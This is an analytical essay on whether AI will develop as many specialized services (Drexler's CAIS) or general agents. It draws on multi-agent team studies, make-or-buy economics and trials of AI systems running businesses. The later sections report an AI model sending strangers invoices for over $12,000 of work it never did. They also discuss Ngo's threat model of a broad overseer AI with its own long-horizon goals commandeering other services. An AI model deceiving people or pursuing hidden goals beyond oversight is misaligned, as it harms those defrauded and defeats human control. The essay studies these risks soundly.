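The strongest evidence that the threshold may have moved comes from larger jobs. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 agents 200 programs to rebuild. The agents could run each original program and read its documentation, but could not see its code. Teams did better than a single agent but cost three to seven times as much. The gains were largest on the easier programs, where a capability ceiling would imply the smallest gains.

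Budgets were not equal in this study, so we can't tell whether the single agent would have caught up with more money. Among the teams, money was best spent on planning workers, who tried out different features of the original program and reported what they found. A lead agent that used workers only for planning, then wrote and tested the program itself, did as well as one that delegated at every stage, for half the cost. Adding planning workers kept bringing in new information, up to the maximum of 16, but adding programmers stopped helping after four, because they split the code into more files for the lead to fit together.

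The pattern was different in a smaller test on 16 software libraries, where delegating the programming helped most. The agents received a skeleton of each library, with its files and an outline of each function. The skeleton supplied the interfaces, so the agents did not have to agree on them. This is weak evidence, because there were only 16 libraries and nearly all current models complete them, but it is what one would expect if the hard part of dividing work is deciding where to divide it.

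Better models do not automatically make better teams. When Samway and colleagues let agents message each other during the work, the stronger models wrote more, but their teams did no better than without messages, and teams of the weakest model did worse. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* found that OpenAI's o3 reached 17 percent of the best possible group result on a cooperative task, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 percent, although both had instructions to maximize the group's revenue. Whether a team helps seems to depend more on how much there is to find out, and on whether the lead uses its workers to find it out, than on how often one agent succeeds, so the threshold has probably not just moved higher.

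Each of these teams had one shared task. AI services would often work for different customers, and privacy is a good reason to keep them separate. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) measured how much that separation can reduce performance. Several researchers had jobs to run on one limited computing budget. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving all of them achieved 64 percent of the best possible value. Separate agents for each researcher achieved 30 percent when they could message each other and 7 percent when they could not.

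In a second setting, agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents succeeded 92.8 percent of the time, close to the single agent's 96.8 percent. When the facts arrived over several calls, the teams' success rate fell to 56.9 percent, while the single agent's fell only to 92.6 percent. The agents had the same skills in both cases, so the loss came from dividing the context. Some of this loss was avoidable, since the success rate of Claude Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent after the researchers told them to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from any caller.

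### Specialists with different training

Differently trained models matter most for CAIS, but there is less evidence about them. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. Centralized mixed teams did 12.6 percentage points worse than teams made only of the stronger model, while mixed teams that debated did 2 points better, mostly because of their stronger member. But these models differed in general ability, and nobody had trained them for different parts of the job.

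Samway and colleagues found that a strong lead model with cheap models as planners got 47.5 percent of the gain of an all-strong team for 13.9 percent of the extra cost. When the same cheap models wrote code, the team did worse than the strong model alone. The planning result supports Tomašev and colleagues' price argument for cheaper models, but the workers were again cheap generalists, not specialists.

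Some evidence suggests that models with different training can add something to a group that copies of one model can't. *MoCo* (2026), a study of methods for combining models, found that groups solved some problems that none of their members could solve alone. But according to *Compositional RL* (2026), a capable general model's scores on ordinary benchmarks don't predict how well it will combine with others. A buyer of AI services therefore couldn't assemble a good team just by picking the top scorer in each field.

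Drexler's example of specialization was the translation network of Shazeer and colleagues, a type of model now called a mixture of experts. Many large language models use the same design. In *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), Jiang and colleagues found hardly any specialization by subject, such as one expert for biology and another for law. Their router, the component that chooses the experts for each token, used nearly the same mix for biology abstracts as for philosophy papers, and its choices matched syntax more closely than subject. In *OLMoE* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues found clearer specialization by subject, especially for computer code and scientific papers, in a model with 64 small experts in each layer, compared with eight in Mixtral.

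Division of labor inside a network can therefore follow subjects but doesn't have to, and it saves computing either way. Training divides the work in whatever way reduces the model's errors, and an expert that handles indentation in code and certain words in English serves that purpose as well as any other. CAIS needs divisions that people can recognize, because a customer can't order, test or replace a service whose task nobody can name.

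## When is it cheaper to build a capability in than to buy it?

A company that knows which service it needs still has to decide whether to buy it or provide it internally, which economists call the make-or-buy decision. Their explanations of this decision are the main theoretical reason to expect many suppliers of AI instead of one.

### Why firms exist

Coase (1937) pointed out in *The Nature of the Firm* that prices do not coordinate production inside a company, though economists in the 1930s usually described production as coordinated by prices. A worker moves to another department because a manager told him to, not because that department bid more for his time. If prices could coordinate everything at no cost, the company would not need the manager.

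Coase argued that using prices costs something. A buyer has to find out the prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A long-term contract saves some negotiation, but the further ahead it runs, the less the buyer knows about what he will want. An employment contract avoids this problem because the worker agrees, for a wage, to follow directions within certain limits, and the employer can decide the details later.

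Coase thought that one big firm doesn't produce everything because each additional activity is harder to manage, and because managers of large firms more often put people and equipment to the wrong use. A firm therefore grows until organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as making it on the market or leaving it to another firm. It reaches that point sooner if its activities are far apart or unlike one another. A sales tax makes companies larger because it falls on exchanges between companies but not on the same work done inside one.

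General-purpose AI weakens one of these reasons for having firms. Under Coase's theory, one reason to hire employees is that an employer can decide the details of each task as the work goes along. A company that rents a language model can do much the same, so it can buy this kind of flexible work by the minute.

### Williamson's three conditions

Coase's idea was hard to test because an economist could always find some transaction cost to explain an arrangement after the fact. Oliver Williamson set out to derive predictions from it. His Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), starts from two assumptions about people. They cannot foresee everything, so complex contracts have gaps, and people may exploit those gaps when the stakes are high. The main concern is then how well the two parties can adapt when something unexpected happens.

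Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, summarizes the three properties of a transaction that Williamson thought decisive:

- Asset specificity is the degree to which an investment loses its value outside one relationship. A company that buys standard laptops can change suppliers tomorrow, but one that designed its warehouse around a single supplier's machines cannot.
- Uncertainty is the difficulty of specifying the work in advance and checking it afterwards.
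- Frequency is how often the need recurs. A new department has fixed costs, which only repeated use can justify.

Markets work well for generic goods. As goods become more specialized, surprises can do more damage, and the advantage shifts to doing the work internally. Joint ventures and long partnerships fall between these two options.

The theory has held up fairly well for the outsourcing of information systems, a field close to AI services. Klotz cites a review of 191 articles on the subject, which found that asset specificity, uncertainty and the strategic importance of the work were the most consistent predictors of companies' decisions. Frequency was not among them. Companies that outsourced mainly to save money were less satisfied with the result.

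### The hold-up problem

Specific investments cause trouble even when both sides are honest. Suppose a buyer must spend 60 adapting its systems to one supplier's product. The product is then worth 100 to the buyer, and the supplier can provide it for 20. The joint gain is 100 − 20 − 60 = 20, so the project is worth doing.

If the two negotiate the price only after the buyer has adapted, the buyer has already spent the 60. They bargain over the remaining surplus of 100 − 20 = 80. With an even split, the buyer pays a price of 60 and each side gets 40. After subtracting the 60 it spent on adapting, the buyer loses 20. A buyer who foresees this won't adapt, so nobody gets the joint gain of 20, a problem economists call hold-up.

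The parties could fix the price in advance, and any price between 20 and 40 would leave both better off. This works only if the contract also covers everything else the supplier could change later, such as speed or quality. The supplier could instead pay half the cost of adapting, and each side would then gain 10.

A rival supplier also helps. Suppose the buyer, once it has adapted, could get a net benefit of v by going to the rival. The buyer and the original supplier then split only the 80 − v that their deal adds, so the buyer gets v + (80 − v)/2, or 40 + v/2. It recovers its 60 if v is at least 40, so even a rival that is worse than the original supplier can be enough.

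Finally, the buyer could buy the supplier, so that the merged company earns the 20 without any bargaining. Merging has a drawback, though, even if avoiding bargaining seems to favor large firms. According to the property-rights theory of Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore, people invest less in assets that someone else controls. Control matters because no contract covers everything, and the owner of an asset decides how to use it in situations the contract doesn't cover.

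Suppose the supplier's founder could spend effort costing her 25 on an improvement worth 60 to her other customers. As the owner, she would do it even if bargaining left her only half the value, 30. After the merger, the buyer owns the product and can use her improvement without rewarding her, so she has little reason to make it. The merger then gains 20 but loses 35, the improvement's value minus the cost of her effort. By this theory, control of an asset should go to whichever side's investment matters more.

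### Dependence on an AI supplier

Specialized AI companies make many investments that are worth little outside one business relationship. *Going Headless?* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) gives examples from partnerships with providers of general-purpose agents. A legal AI company might fit its software to one provider's format for calling tools, adapt its permissions to that provider's identity system, and tune its product to rank high in the provider's listings. The provider can later change the ranking or launch a competing feature without changing the contract. In 2023 Wolfram, which makes mathematical software, offered a plugin for OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI was free to end the whole plugin program, and later did.

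A company that builds on someone else's model can also lose access to it. In June 2025 Windsurf, which makes a coding assistant, lost most of its direct access to Anthropic's Claude models. Its chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had given less than five days' notice. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf looked for Claude capacity through other providers and offered its users Google's Gemini at a discount.

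This case fits the property-rights theory better than the textbook account of hold-up, because Anthropic used its ownership of the model to decide who could use it, not to bargain for a higher price. Windsurf could switch models quickly because coding assistants send text to a model and get text back, so little of its product depended on Claude. But switching did not change the preference of customers who wanted Claude.

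Hydari and Muzaffar advise specialized companies to invest most in assets that are useful with any agent provider, such as records of evidence and procedures for professional review. In the hold-up example, this means raising v. They also apply the property-rights argument. A general agent provider can spread the cost of better planning over customers in every field, but only an accounting specialist has much reason to build good systems for audit evidence, and it will do so only if it controls those systems.

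### Hanson's answer to the critics

Robin Hanson used the make-or-buy literature to defend Drexler's model. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* he compares the fear of a single dominant AI with Marx and Engels's prediction that a monopolist would take over each industry and the monopolists would then merge. Both depend partly on "lumpiness", the idea that some large set of tasks is much cheaper to do together than apart.

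According to Hanson, research on real firms finds that activity is concentrated in large firms only to a limited degree. A firm tends to do better making something internally if the work needs tight coordination with its central decisions, or if a useful contract with an outsider is hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms are usually more efficient, so most scholars don't expect unregulated firms to become huge. Hanson thinks people who fear large AI suppliers should remove the artificial advantages of size, such as patent pools, the fixed costs of complying with regulation, and taxes on exchanges between firms but not within them. Coase made this last point about the sales tax.

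The critics argue from economies of scope, such as the savings Ngo expected from merging services that need the same faculties. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher whom Hanson quotes, added that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained as one piece had already beaten systems assembled from designed parts. Shah expected services to come first, but he thought a single general agent would outperform them at most tasks once someone could build it. Hanson replied that even the best learning systems of 2019 had a lot of internal structure and that larger ones would need more.

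The critics have been more accurate so far about the design of models, since general models overtook many specialized ones. But economies of scope do not by themselves lead to one large firm. One bakery can share its oven with another by renting it out, so the two need a common owner only if renting is troublesome.

The same applies to a trained model. In the earlier training example, 100 separate systems took 1,000 units to train, while one system that could do all 100 tasks took 109. Suppose 100 companies each need one of the tasks. Each company could spend 10 units to train its own system, or 1.09 plus transaction costs to rent the shared one at cost, so renting is cheaper as long as its transaction costs stay below 8.91. The companies can get nearly all the savings from shared faculties without merging. Merging makes sense only if managing them as one company costs less than the transactions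 it replaces.

However, if only one company owns such a system, it doesn't have to sell at cost. It can charge almost 10 and keep most of the savings. Economies of scope can therefore make a model's owner rich without making it the employer of everyone who uses the model.

### Models, products and companies

Hanson and the critics were partly arguing about different boundaries. A model's boundary contains the abilities that developers train together in one set of weights. A product is what a customer buys, which may be a model plus instructions, tools, records and a promise of support. A company is a set of people and assets under common control. Comparisons between AI and firms tend to merge the three, probably because a human expert usually works for one employer, whereas a thousand companies can use the same model at once.

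*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) describes an industry in which companies already differ in what they build and what they buy. Anthropic and OpenAI train their own models and also sell agents. Harvey, Sierra and Decagon customize models that other companies trained. A single product can also send different requests to models from different companies.

Economies of scope in training affect which capabilities are combined in one model, whereas Coase and Williamson explain which activities a company does itself and which it buys. An economy could therefore have thousands of competing AI companies, as Hanson expects, whose products all run on two or three models. That would be a poor outcome for CAIS, because Drexler's checks between services depend on diversity among the systems, which separate companies don't provide if they use the same models.

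In early 2026 many investors expected companies to use coding agents to write their own replacements for the software they rented, and a leading index of software shares fell by about 25 percent in one quarter. Klotz thinks this expectation is overstated for most kinds of business software. Operation and maintenance are commonly estimated to make up 60 to 80 percent of a program's lifetime cost. If writing the program makes up 30 percent and AI cuts that part by four fifths, the total falls by only 24 percent. AI may also make maintenance cheaper, which would increase the saving.

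Klotz also argues that a company that builds software this way has not really brought the work in-house, because it owns the code but depends on an outside supplier for the AI that writes and repairs it. In Williamson's terms, this is a hybrid between market and firm. The company has swapped a software supplier for a model supplier, which may be easier to replace because most coding agents can work on the same code.

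### Which costs does AI reduce?

AI can lower both the cost of using markets and the cost of managing a company, and the make-or-buy decision depends on the difference between them. Suppose a task costs the same to perform either way, but buying it adds 10 in transaction costs and managing it internally adds 8, so the company does it internally. If AI halves both costs, to 5 and 4, the company still does it internally. If AI cuts transaction costs by 60 percent and management costs by 40 percent, they become 4 and 4.8, and the company buys.

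Shahidi and colleagues expect search costs to fall a great deal, because an agent can request and compare many quotes at once for the price of some computing. But agents can also make search harder for the other side. When applying for a job takes almost no effort, employers receive so many applications that they struggle to find the right candidate. Sellers may also make prices deliberately confusing. Price differences between sellers largely survived the arrival of the internet, which many economists had predicted would eliminate them.

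**Contracting.** An agent can hold many negotiations at once and let them run for months. Between AI services, much of the negotiation is technical. In Hydari and Muzaffar's example, one service writes dates with the month first and another expects the year first. Shared standards reduce this work. If 20 services each need a custom connection to every other, there are 190 connections to maintain, but if they all follow one standard, 20 are enough. Cheaper drafting also lets companies write longer contracts, but it doesn't let them foresee what they will want in three years, so the gaps in contracts that worried Williamson will shrink but not disappear.

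**Monitoring.** Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, offer a formula for the cost of checking a task that involves k suppliers:

cost = b × k^γ + d × q × k²

Here b and d are constants. The first term is the cost of checking each supplier's work separately. It grows slowly if γ is below 1, which requires that the buyer can reuse its tests. The second term is the cost of checking that the suppliers' results are consistent, where q measures how closely those results depend on each other.

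Suppose b and d are 1 and γ is one half. If the results are independent (q = 0), going from 4 suppliers to 16 raises the cost from 2 to 4. If q is only 0.1, the cost rises from 3.6 to 29.6. So buying from many small services is affordable for research or document work, where a buyer can judge each piece separately, but not for something like a bank's central ledger, where every entry has to agree with the others. Klein and Wieczorek chose the formula for convenience and did not estimate it from data, so these numbers illustrate the argument but are not evidence for it.

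**Opportunism.** Companies spend money on supervision and incentives because most people would rather not work. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, suggest that developers could design AI agents without this reluctance, which would make much supervision unnecessary. They also warn that nobody can be sure what goals a trained agent is pursuing, so a company that stops checking its agents might not notice if they pursue the wrong ones.

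Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025) suggest in *Transformative AI and Firms* that very capable AI would make opportunism less relevant to the boundaries of firms. This seems doubtful for hold-up, the kind of opportunism that matters most here, because it comes from the interests of the companies that own the assets, and these remain when AI agents do the negotiating. A perfectly loyal agent would presumably bargain harder for its owner. Chatterji and colleagues also expect AI infrastructure to become extremely valuable, which would make its ownership more important.

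Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, calls the expense of handing work from one agent to another "contextual transaction cost". Liu compared single agents with several kinds of team on software repair, legal review and questions about documents. With commercial models, teams that shared a memory averaged slightly higher quality than a single agent, 94 against 92 points. Liu's efficiency score, which subtracts for computing, checking and handoffs, was 45 for the team and 81 for the single agent. Each arrangement had only 12 runs, and the comparison was unfavorable to teams because the single agent always completed the tasks.

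Unlike the other costs, the cost of handoffs between agents doesn't necessarily fall when companies merge. Two agents have to exchange the same information whether or not the same company owns them. Expensive handoffs are therefore a reason to give each agent a larger job, but not by themselves a reason to have larger companies. Confidential information is an exception. A hospital may be able to show its own agent a patient's full record but have to send an outside service an edited version, in which case the hospital's own agent has more information to work with.

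### Will AI make companies larger or smaller?

Shahidi and colleagues predict significant shifts in make-or-buy decisions, but they don't predict whether firms will build more or buy more. They expect agents to search, negotiate and monitor cheaply, which by itself favors buying. But they leave open whether successful sellers of agents will need to train their own models. If they do, the market for agents could become as concentrated as the market for models.

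Hadfield and Koh give reasons to expect larger companies. A company that uses more agents collects more data for improving them, and it can copy each improvement to all of them. They also describe an economic model in which companies merge or split depending on the cost of keeping different capabilities together. As that cost falls and different markets come to need the same capabilities, the economy switches suddenly from many specialized companies to a few large ones, each active in many industries. They add that large companies don't necessarily have the power to raise prices.

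The weak point is the assumption that AI agents can coordinate at scale with little overhead. In the agent teams that Kim and colleagues studied, the number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. Faster communication raises Coase's limit on firm size, but these results give no reason to think it removes the limit.

Klein and Wieczorek predict a "Great Unbundling" in some industries, with small specialists doing the work and a few very large companies connecting them with customers. They accept that better monitoring could support larger companies where knowledge is stable, as in logistics or manufacturing. But they argue that in law, medicine and software, knowledge goes out of date so fast that keeping up with it internally costs too much. A legal research service can spread the cost of following new rules over hundreds of clients, while a company that does its own research bears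 the cost alone.

This is a good argument for buying, but a weaker one for buying from small specialists. The developer of a general model can spread the cost of keeping up with the law over millions of customers. A specialist needs something the developer lacks, such as private records or a professional's signature. Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds infrastructure for AI agents in businesses, and they have not tested their prediction against data on company sizes. They do propose a test of the model behind it, which is whether connecting one more service to a mature system takes about the same amount of work however many services the system already has.

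Both predictions could come true, because training costs could leave a few companies in control of the best models while cheap contracting lets thousands of small companies sell products based on them. Chatterji and colleagues point out that concentrated control of AI would raise costs and reduce profits for the companies that depend on it. What model owners could charge would then depend on how good the next-best model was and how hard it was to switch.

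## Who combines the work of specialists?

Whether a company does each part of its work itself or buys it from others, someone has to decide which parts to combine and for what purpose. A restaurant needs a cook, a builder and an accountant, but none of them has to know whether the street can support another restaurant. In CAIS this decision matters for safety as well as efficiency, because whoever combines the services can use all of them.

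### Judgment under uncertainty

Frank Knight gave the classic account of this job in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He separated risk, where people can work out the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. An insurer with records of thousands of houses can estimate how many will burn down next year and set its prices accordingly. Nobody has such records for a new restaurant on a particular street, so someone has to make a judgment and bear the consequences. Knight's entrepreneur promises the specialists fixed wages, decides what they will work on, and keeps any profit or takes the loss. Much of the judgment is about people, as when an owner who can't check an engineer's calculations has to decide whether the engineer is competent.

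An AI system that has studied thousands of failed restaurants might judge a restaurant's location better than the owner does, but the owner would still lose the money if the system was wrong. AI therefore makes it easier to separate judging from bearing the loss. Large companies already do this to some extent, since hired executives make decisions with shareholders' money.

### Passing hard problems upward

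Luis Garicano's model of knowledge hierarchies, published in 2000, explains a different part of a manager's work. Workers try to solve each problem themselves and pass the ones they can't solve to people who know more, so the experts spend no time on easy cases. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his job this way in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

Suppose each worker meets ten problems a day and can solve eight of them. An expert who can answer 40 questions a day can support 20 workers. If the workers learn to solve nine problems out of ten, the same expert can support 40.

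*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) adds AI to this model. All the AI agents have the same fixed level of knowledge, and computing is plentiful compared with human time. If the AI knows about as much as an ordinary worker, the best human experts switch to supporting AI workers, and the most knowledgeable human workers replace them as experts for the rest. The remaining workers know less and ask more questions, so each expert can support fewer of them, and firms become smaller and less productive.

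AI with expert-level knowledge has the opposite effect. The least knowledgeable people take their questions to the AI, and the weakest human experts go back to routine work, where they need little help. Firms become larger and more productive. The most knowledgeable people gain in both cases. If the AI can only give advice, the least knowledgeable people gain the most, but the economy produces less.

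In this model, the place of AI in a hierarchy depends on how much it knows, and whoever is at the top need not be a person. But the model measures knowledge on a single scale, so anyone who can solve a hard problem can also solve every easier one. The manager of a chemical plant knows no more chemistry than the chemists but has the advantage of knowing something about several fields, which a single scale can't represent.

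### Lazear's jack-of-all-trades

The economist Edward Lazear modeled this kind of generalist in *Entrepreneurship*, a 2003 working paper that the *Journal of Labor Economics* published in 2005. In the simplest version, each person has two skills, x₁ and x₂. An employer pays a specialist only for the better one:

specialist's income = max(x₁, x₂)

An entrepreneur can hire other people to do the work, but she has to know enough about each field to judge them. Her weaker skill therefore limits the business:

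entrepreneur's income = λ × min(x₁, x₂)

Here λ is the market value of entrepreneurial talent. A person does better as an entrepreneur if the stronger skill is less than λ times the weaker one. With λ at 1.5, the incomes are:

| Skills | Income as a specialist | Income as an entrepreneur |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 2 | 9 | 3 |
| 5 and 5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 9 and 9 | 9 | 13.5 |

Someone with skill levels of 9 and 2 in two fields should specialize, and someone with 5 in both should start a business. Few people have time to reach 9 in both, but a developer can train an AI system to that level. The system therefore avoids the human trade-off between depth and balance, and is both as good as the best specialist and the best entrepreneur.

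The figure of 13.5 would probably not last, however. Lazear treats λ partly as a price, which settles at the level where enough people choose to start businesses. Nobody gains by starting one when λ is 1, but a system with skills of 9 and 9 gains at any value above 1. If many competing suppliers offered such systems, λ would therefore fall toward 1. At a λ of 1.1, the person with skills of 5 and 5 would earn 5.5 from a business instead of 7.5. The ability to combine specialists would then be cheap, unless one company owned the only such system.

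Lazear also proves that each additional independent skill a business requires reduces the supply of entrepreneurs or leaves it unchanged, because fewer people are good enough at everything. He expected the rewards of entrepreneurship to rise as production grew more complex. Complexity would increase the advantage of broadly trained AI for the same reason.

### Evidence on human generalists

Lazear tested the model on graduates of Stanford's business school. The school surveyed its alumni in the late 1990s, and about 5,000, or 40 percent, supplied their job histories. About 24 percent had started at least one business. Among jobs that people took after holding fewer than three roles, 3 percent were at businesses they had helped found, compared with 29 percent of jobs taken after more than 16 roles. One additional role raised the probability of ever having founded a business by about 2.7 percentage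 points, after allowing for years of experience.

Founders tend to do many jobs in a new company, which could produce this result by itself. Lazear therefore counted each founding job as a single role, which roughly halved the estimated effect but did not remove it. He also found that the roles people held after a job were less than a quarter as strongly associated with founding as the roles they held before it, which suggests that variety prepares people to start businesses and isn't just a sign of a versatile person. Among almost 2,000 of the graduates whose transcripts were available, those who had concentrated on one subject also started fewer businesses.

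Other researchers dispute whether varied experience causes people to become entrepreneurs. Orazem et al. (2015) warn that an unobserved innate ability could lead people both to hold varied jobs and to start businesses. Silva (2007) followed the same Italians over time and found that broadening their skills did not make them more likely to become entrepreneurs. Åstebro and Thompson (2011) found that inventors who started businesses had more varied careers, but that people with varied careers had lower household incomes, which suggests a taste for variety more than a valuable skill. The correlation looks solid, but there is much weaker evidence that breadth makes someone a better entrepreneur. Lazear's data mostly record who started a business, not how well it did, and many bad businesses have founders with varied careers.

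Studies of chief executives come closer to measuring the value of breadth. *Generalists versus specialists* (Custodio, Ferreira and Matos, 2013) builds an index of skills that transfer between firms and industries from the résumés of chief executives at 1,500 large American companies from 1993 to 2007. Executives above the median on the index earned 19 percent more than those below it, a difference of nearly a million dollars a year. Companies evidently value breadth, though some of the premium may be bargaining power, since a generalist can more easily leave for another industry.

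Bandiera, Prat and colleagues (2020), in *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance*, collected diaries from 1,114 chief executives in six countries and used an algorithm to find two types of behavior. "Leaders" spent more time in high-level meetings that brought several functions together, while "managers" spent more time in individual meetings with people in core functions such as production. Companies that hired leaders performed better, although the difference took about three years to appear. The researchers attributed the gap to companies having the wrong type for their needs, and some companies were better off with a manager, so the benefit of a chief executive who brings functions together apparently depends on the company.

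### Drexler's manager and Ngo's overseer

Drexler's claim that cross-field management overlaps little with the knowledge it coordinates fits this evidence if the overlap is measured one field at a time. Lazear's entrepreneur needs to know far less accounting than her accountant does, but she needs some knowledge of every field. The claim fits less well where managers handle the harder cases of their staff's work, as in Garicano's hierarchies, because those managers know everything the workers know and more.

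Even where Drexler is right, the system that manages the narrow services might itself be broad. Ngo made this objection in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*. Even after developers have built many bounded services, combining them to do a task nobody has done before takes a broad understanding of the world. If an overseer service learns to do this for arbitrary tasks and has goals of its own, it can use all the other services to pursue those goals.

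Ngo also thought an overseer would be hard to train safely. Developers can reward a translation service after each text, so nothing in its training favors plans that extend beyond the text. An overseer that launches a product or builds a factory has to carry out and monitor its plans over months or years. Its training would probably have to reward success over equally long periods, which could teach it to pursue distant goals.

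Competition makes the problem worse. When a chief executive can no longer improve on one AI's strategic advice or on how another AI carries it out, the company has little reason to keep the executive. It might then give the whole system an open-ended instruction, such as "maximize shareholder value". Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and, according to Ngo, considered it more relevant than other scenarios.

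Ngo guessed that Drexler would answer that the overseer itself could be built from bounded services. Drexler's later framework for large projects does roughly this by separating planners from decision-makers. A planner can have broad knowledge of the world, but its job ends when it delivers the plan. The long-term purpose stays with the people who choose among the plans and in the project's records, so no single AI system needs both broad knowledge and a lasting goal.

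Dividing oversight among successive planners is a good answer in principle, because a planner can have broad knowledge without working over a long horizon. The drawback is that when daily surprises require daily changes to the plan, each new planner has to learn the project's history, which a permanent overseer would already know. Ngo expected the disagreement to depend on how well a divided overseer could compete, and the results for centrally coordinated agent teams suggest that this varies greatly with the task.

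### AI systems that run businesses

Since 2025 several groups have given an AI system a whole business to run, which tests the overseer's job directly. In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. Andon Labs, which set up the shop with Anthropic, reported in its *Safety Report August 2025* that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from Andon staff.

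A second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), used newer models and better tools, and the shop rarely had a losing week. Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite its chief executive.

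Cash ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months in advance until an employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. A separate agent that made custom merchandise was more useful, which Anthropic attributed partly to its clearly different role. One of the most effective changes was a rule requiring the shopkeeper to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. These results favor Drexler's picture of separate roles and set procedures over a general boss, but only weakly, because Anthropic changed the models and tools during the same period.

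Andon Labs then moved on to larger businesses. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a San Francisco shop, and told it to make a profit. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts before Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own rules. By September the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, according to a reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A clerk at the shop said he was almost running the store himself, alongside an AI with a checklist.

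Another trial went worse. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue, and one of them, Qwen 3.8, had sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it had never done.

The latest follow-up is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December 2026, in which three leading models each started five businesses and all 15 lost money. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a browser and the ability to create further agents, but the rules forbade cold outreach (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

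| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first by spending little. It took a 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away customers it could have served. Fable sold permit reports to builders and printed programs for funerals, but spent more on advertising than it earned. The losses exclude the cost of computing. But 77 hours is very short for a new business, and without human founders for comparison, the trial can't show whether people would have done better.

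The models do much better in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs. The simulation tests whether a model can stay organized, but it has fewer surprises than a real shop and no employees trying to trick the model.

Few of the failures, apart from the onion contract, came from a lack of specialist knowledge. Luna could write an attendance policy but did not keep applying it, and the Project Vend shopkeeper could work out a margin but gave it up when a customer asked politely. In Lazear's terms, a business needs at least one more skill, something like persistence and firmness under pressure. A system with skills of 9, 9 and 2 earns 9 as a specialist and only 3 as an entrepreneur, which is a reason to use today's models as services under human direction. But if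 developers raised the third skill from 2 to 7, the system would earn 10.5 as an entrepreneur, more than its 9 as a specialist.

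## When do integrated products beat modular ones?

Whoever combines the work of specialists also has to decide how closely the specialists work together. A bicycle maker can build a modular bicycle by buying standard gears and brakes and bolting them to its frame, or an integrated one by having one team design all of these parts around one another. In an integrated architecture, a change to one part usually forces changes to others. Drexler's model depends on AI being mostly modular, because people can then inspect what passes between the parts. Modular products have often won in the market, but some industries have gone back to integrated ones.

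### Simon's watchmakers

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon gave a famous argument for modules in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). In his example, two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, make watches of 1,000 parts, and customers often interrupt them by phone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora assembles stable groups of ten parts, joins ten groups into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch. When he answers the phone, he loses only his work on the group he was assembling.

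Suppose each part added carries a 1 percent chance of interruption. Tempus then finishes about one attempt in 23,000. Simon estimated that Hora would work about 4,000 times as fast, but counting the parts each man has to place gives about half that. If p is the chance of interruption, the expected number of placements needed to complete a run of n parts is:

E(n) = ((1 − p)^(−n) − 1) / p

Tempus needs about 2.3 million placements per watch. Hora needs to complete 111 assemblies of ten pieces each (100 small groups, ten large ones and the watch itself), at about 10.6 placements per assembly, or 1,174 in all. Simon's estimate of Hora's advantage is higher because he counted only five placements for each of Hora's attempts. Five is the average loss when a group is interrupted, but nine out of ten attempts succeed and take all ten placements.

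The advantage depends heavily on the interruption rate:

| Chance of interruption per part | Placements by Tempus | Placements by Hora | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,316,000 | 1,174 | 1,970 |
| 0.1% | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 0.01% | 1,052 | 1,111 | 0.95 |

When interruptions are very rare, Tempus is slightly faster, because Hora has to handle 110 groups as well as 1,000 parts. A clamp that held half-built watches together would help Tempus about as much as subassemblies help Hora. AI agents already have the equivalent of this clamp, because a program can save its progress. Subassemblies are still useful for catching mistakes, since Hora can test a group of ten parts before building on it.

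Simon thought that complex systems tend to be "nearly decomposable", meaning that interactions within each part are much stronger than those between parts. His example was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Temperatures even out quickly between cubicles and slowly between rooms. An engineer can therefore study one room over an hour without considering the others, and can treat each room as having a single temperature when studying the building over several days. Separate teams can work on a product to the extent that it has this structure. Ngo's complaint about writing his essay was that some intellectual work lacks this structure.

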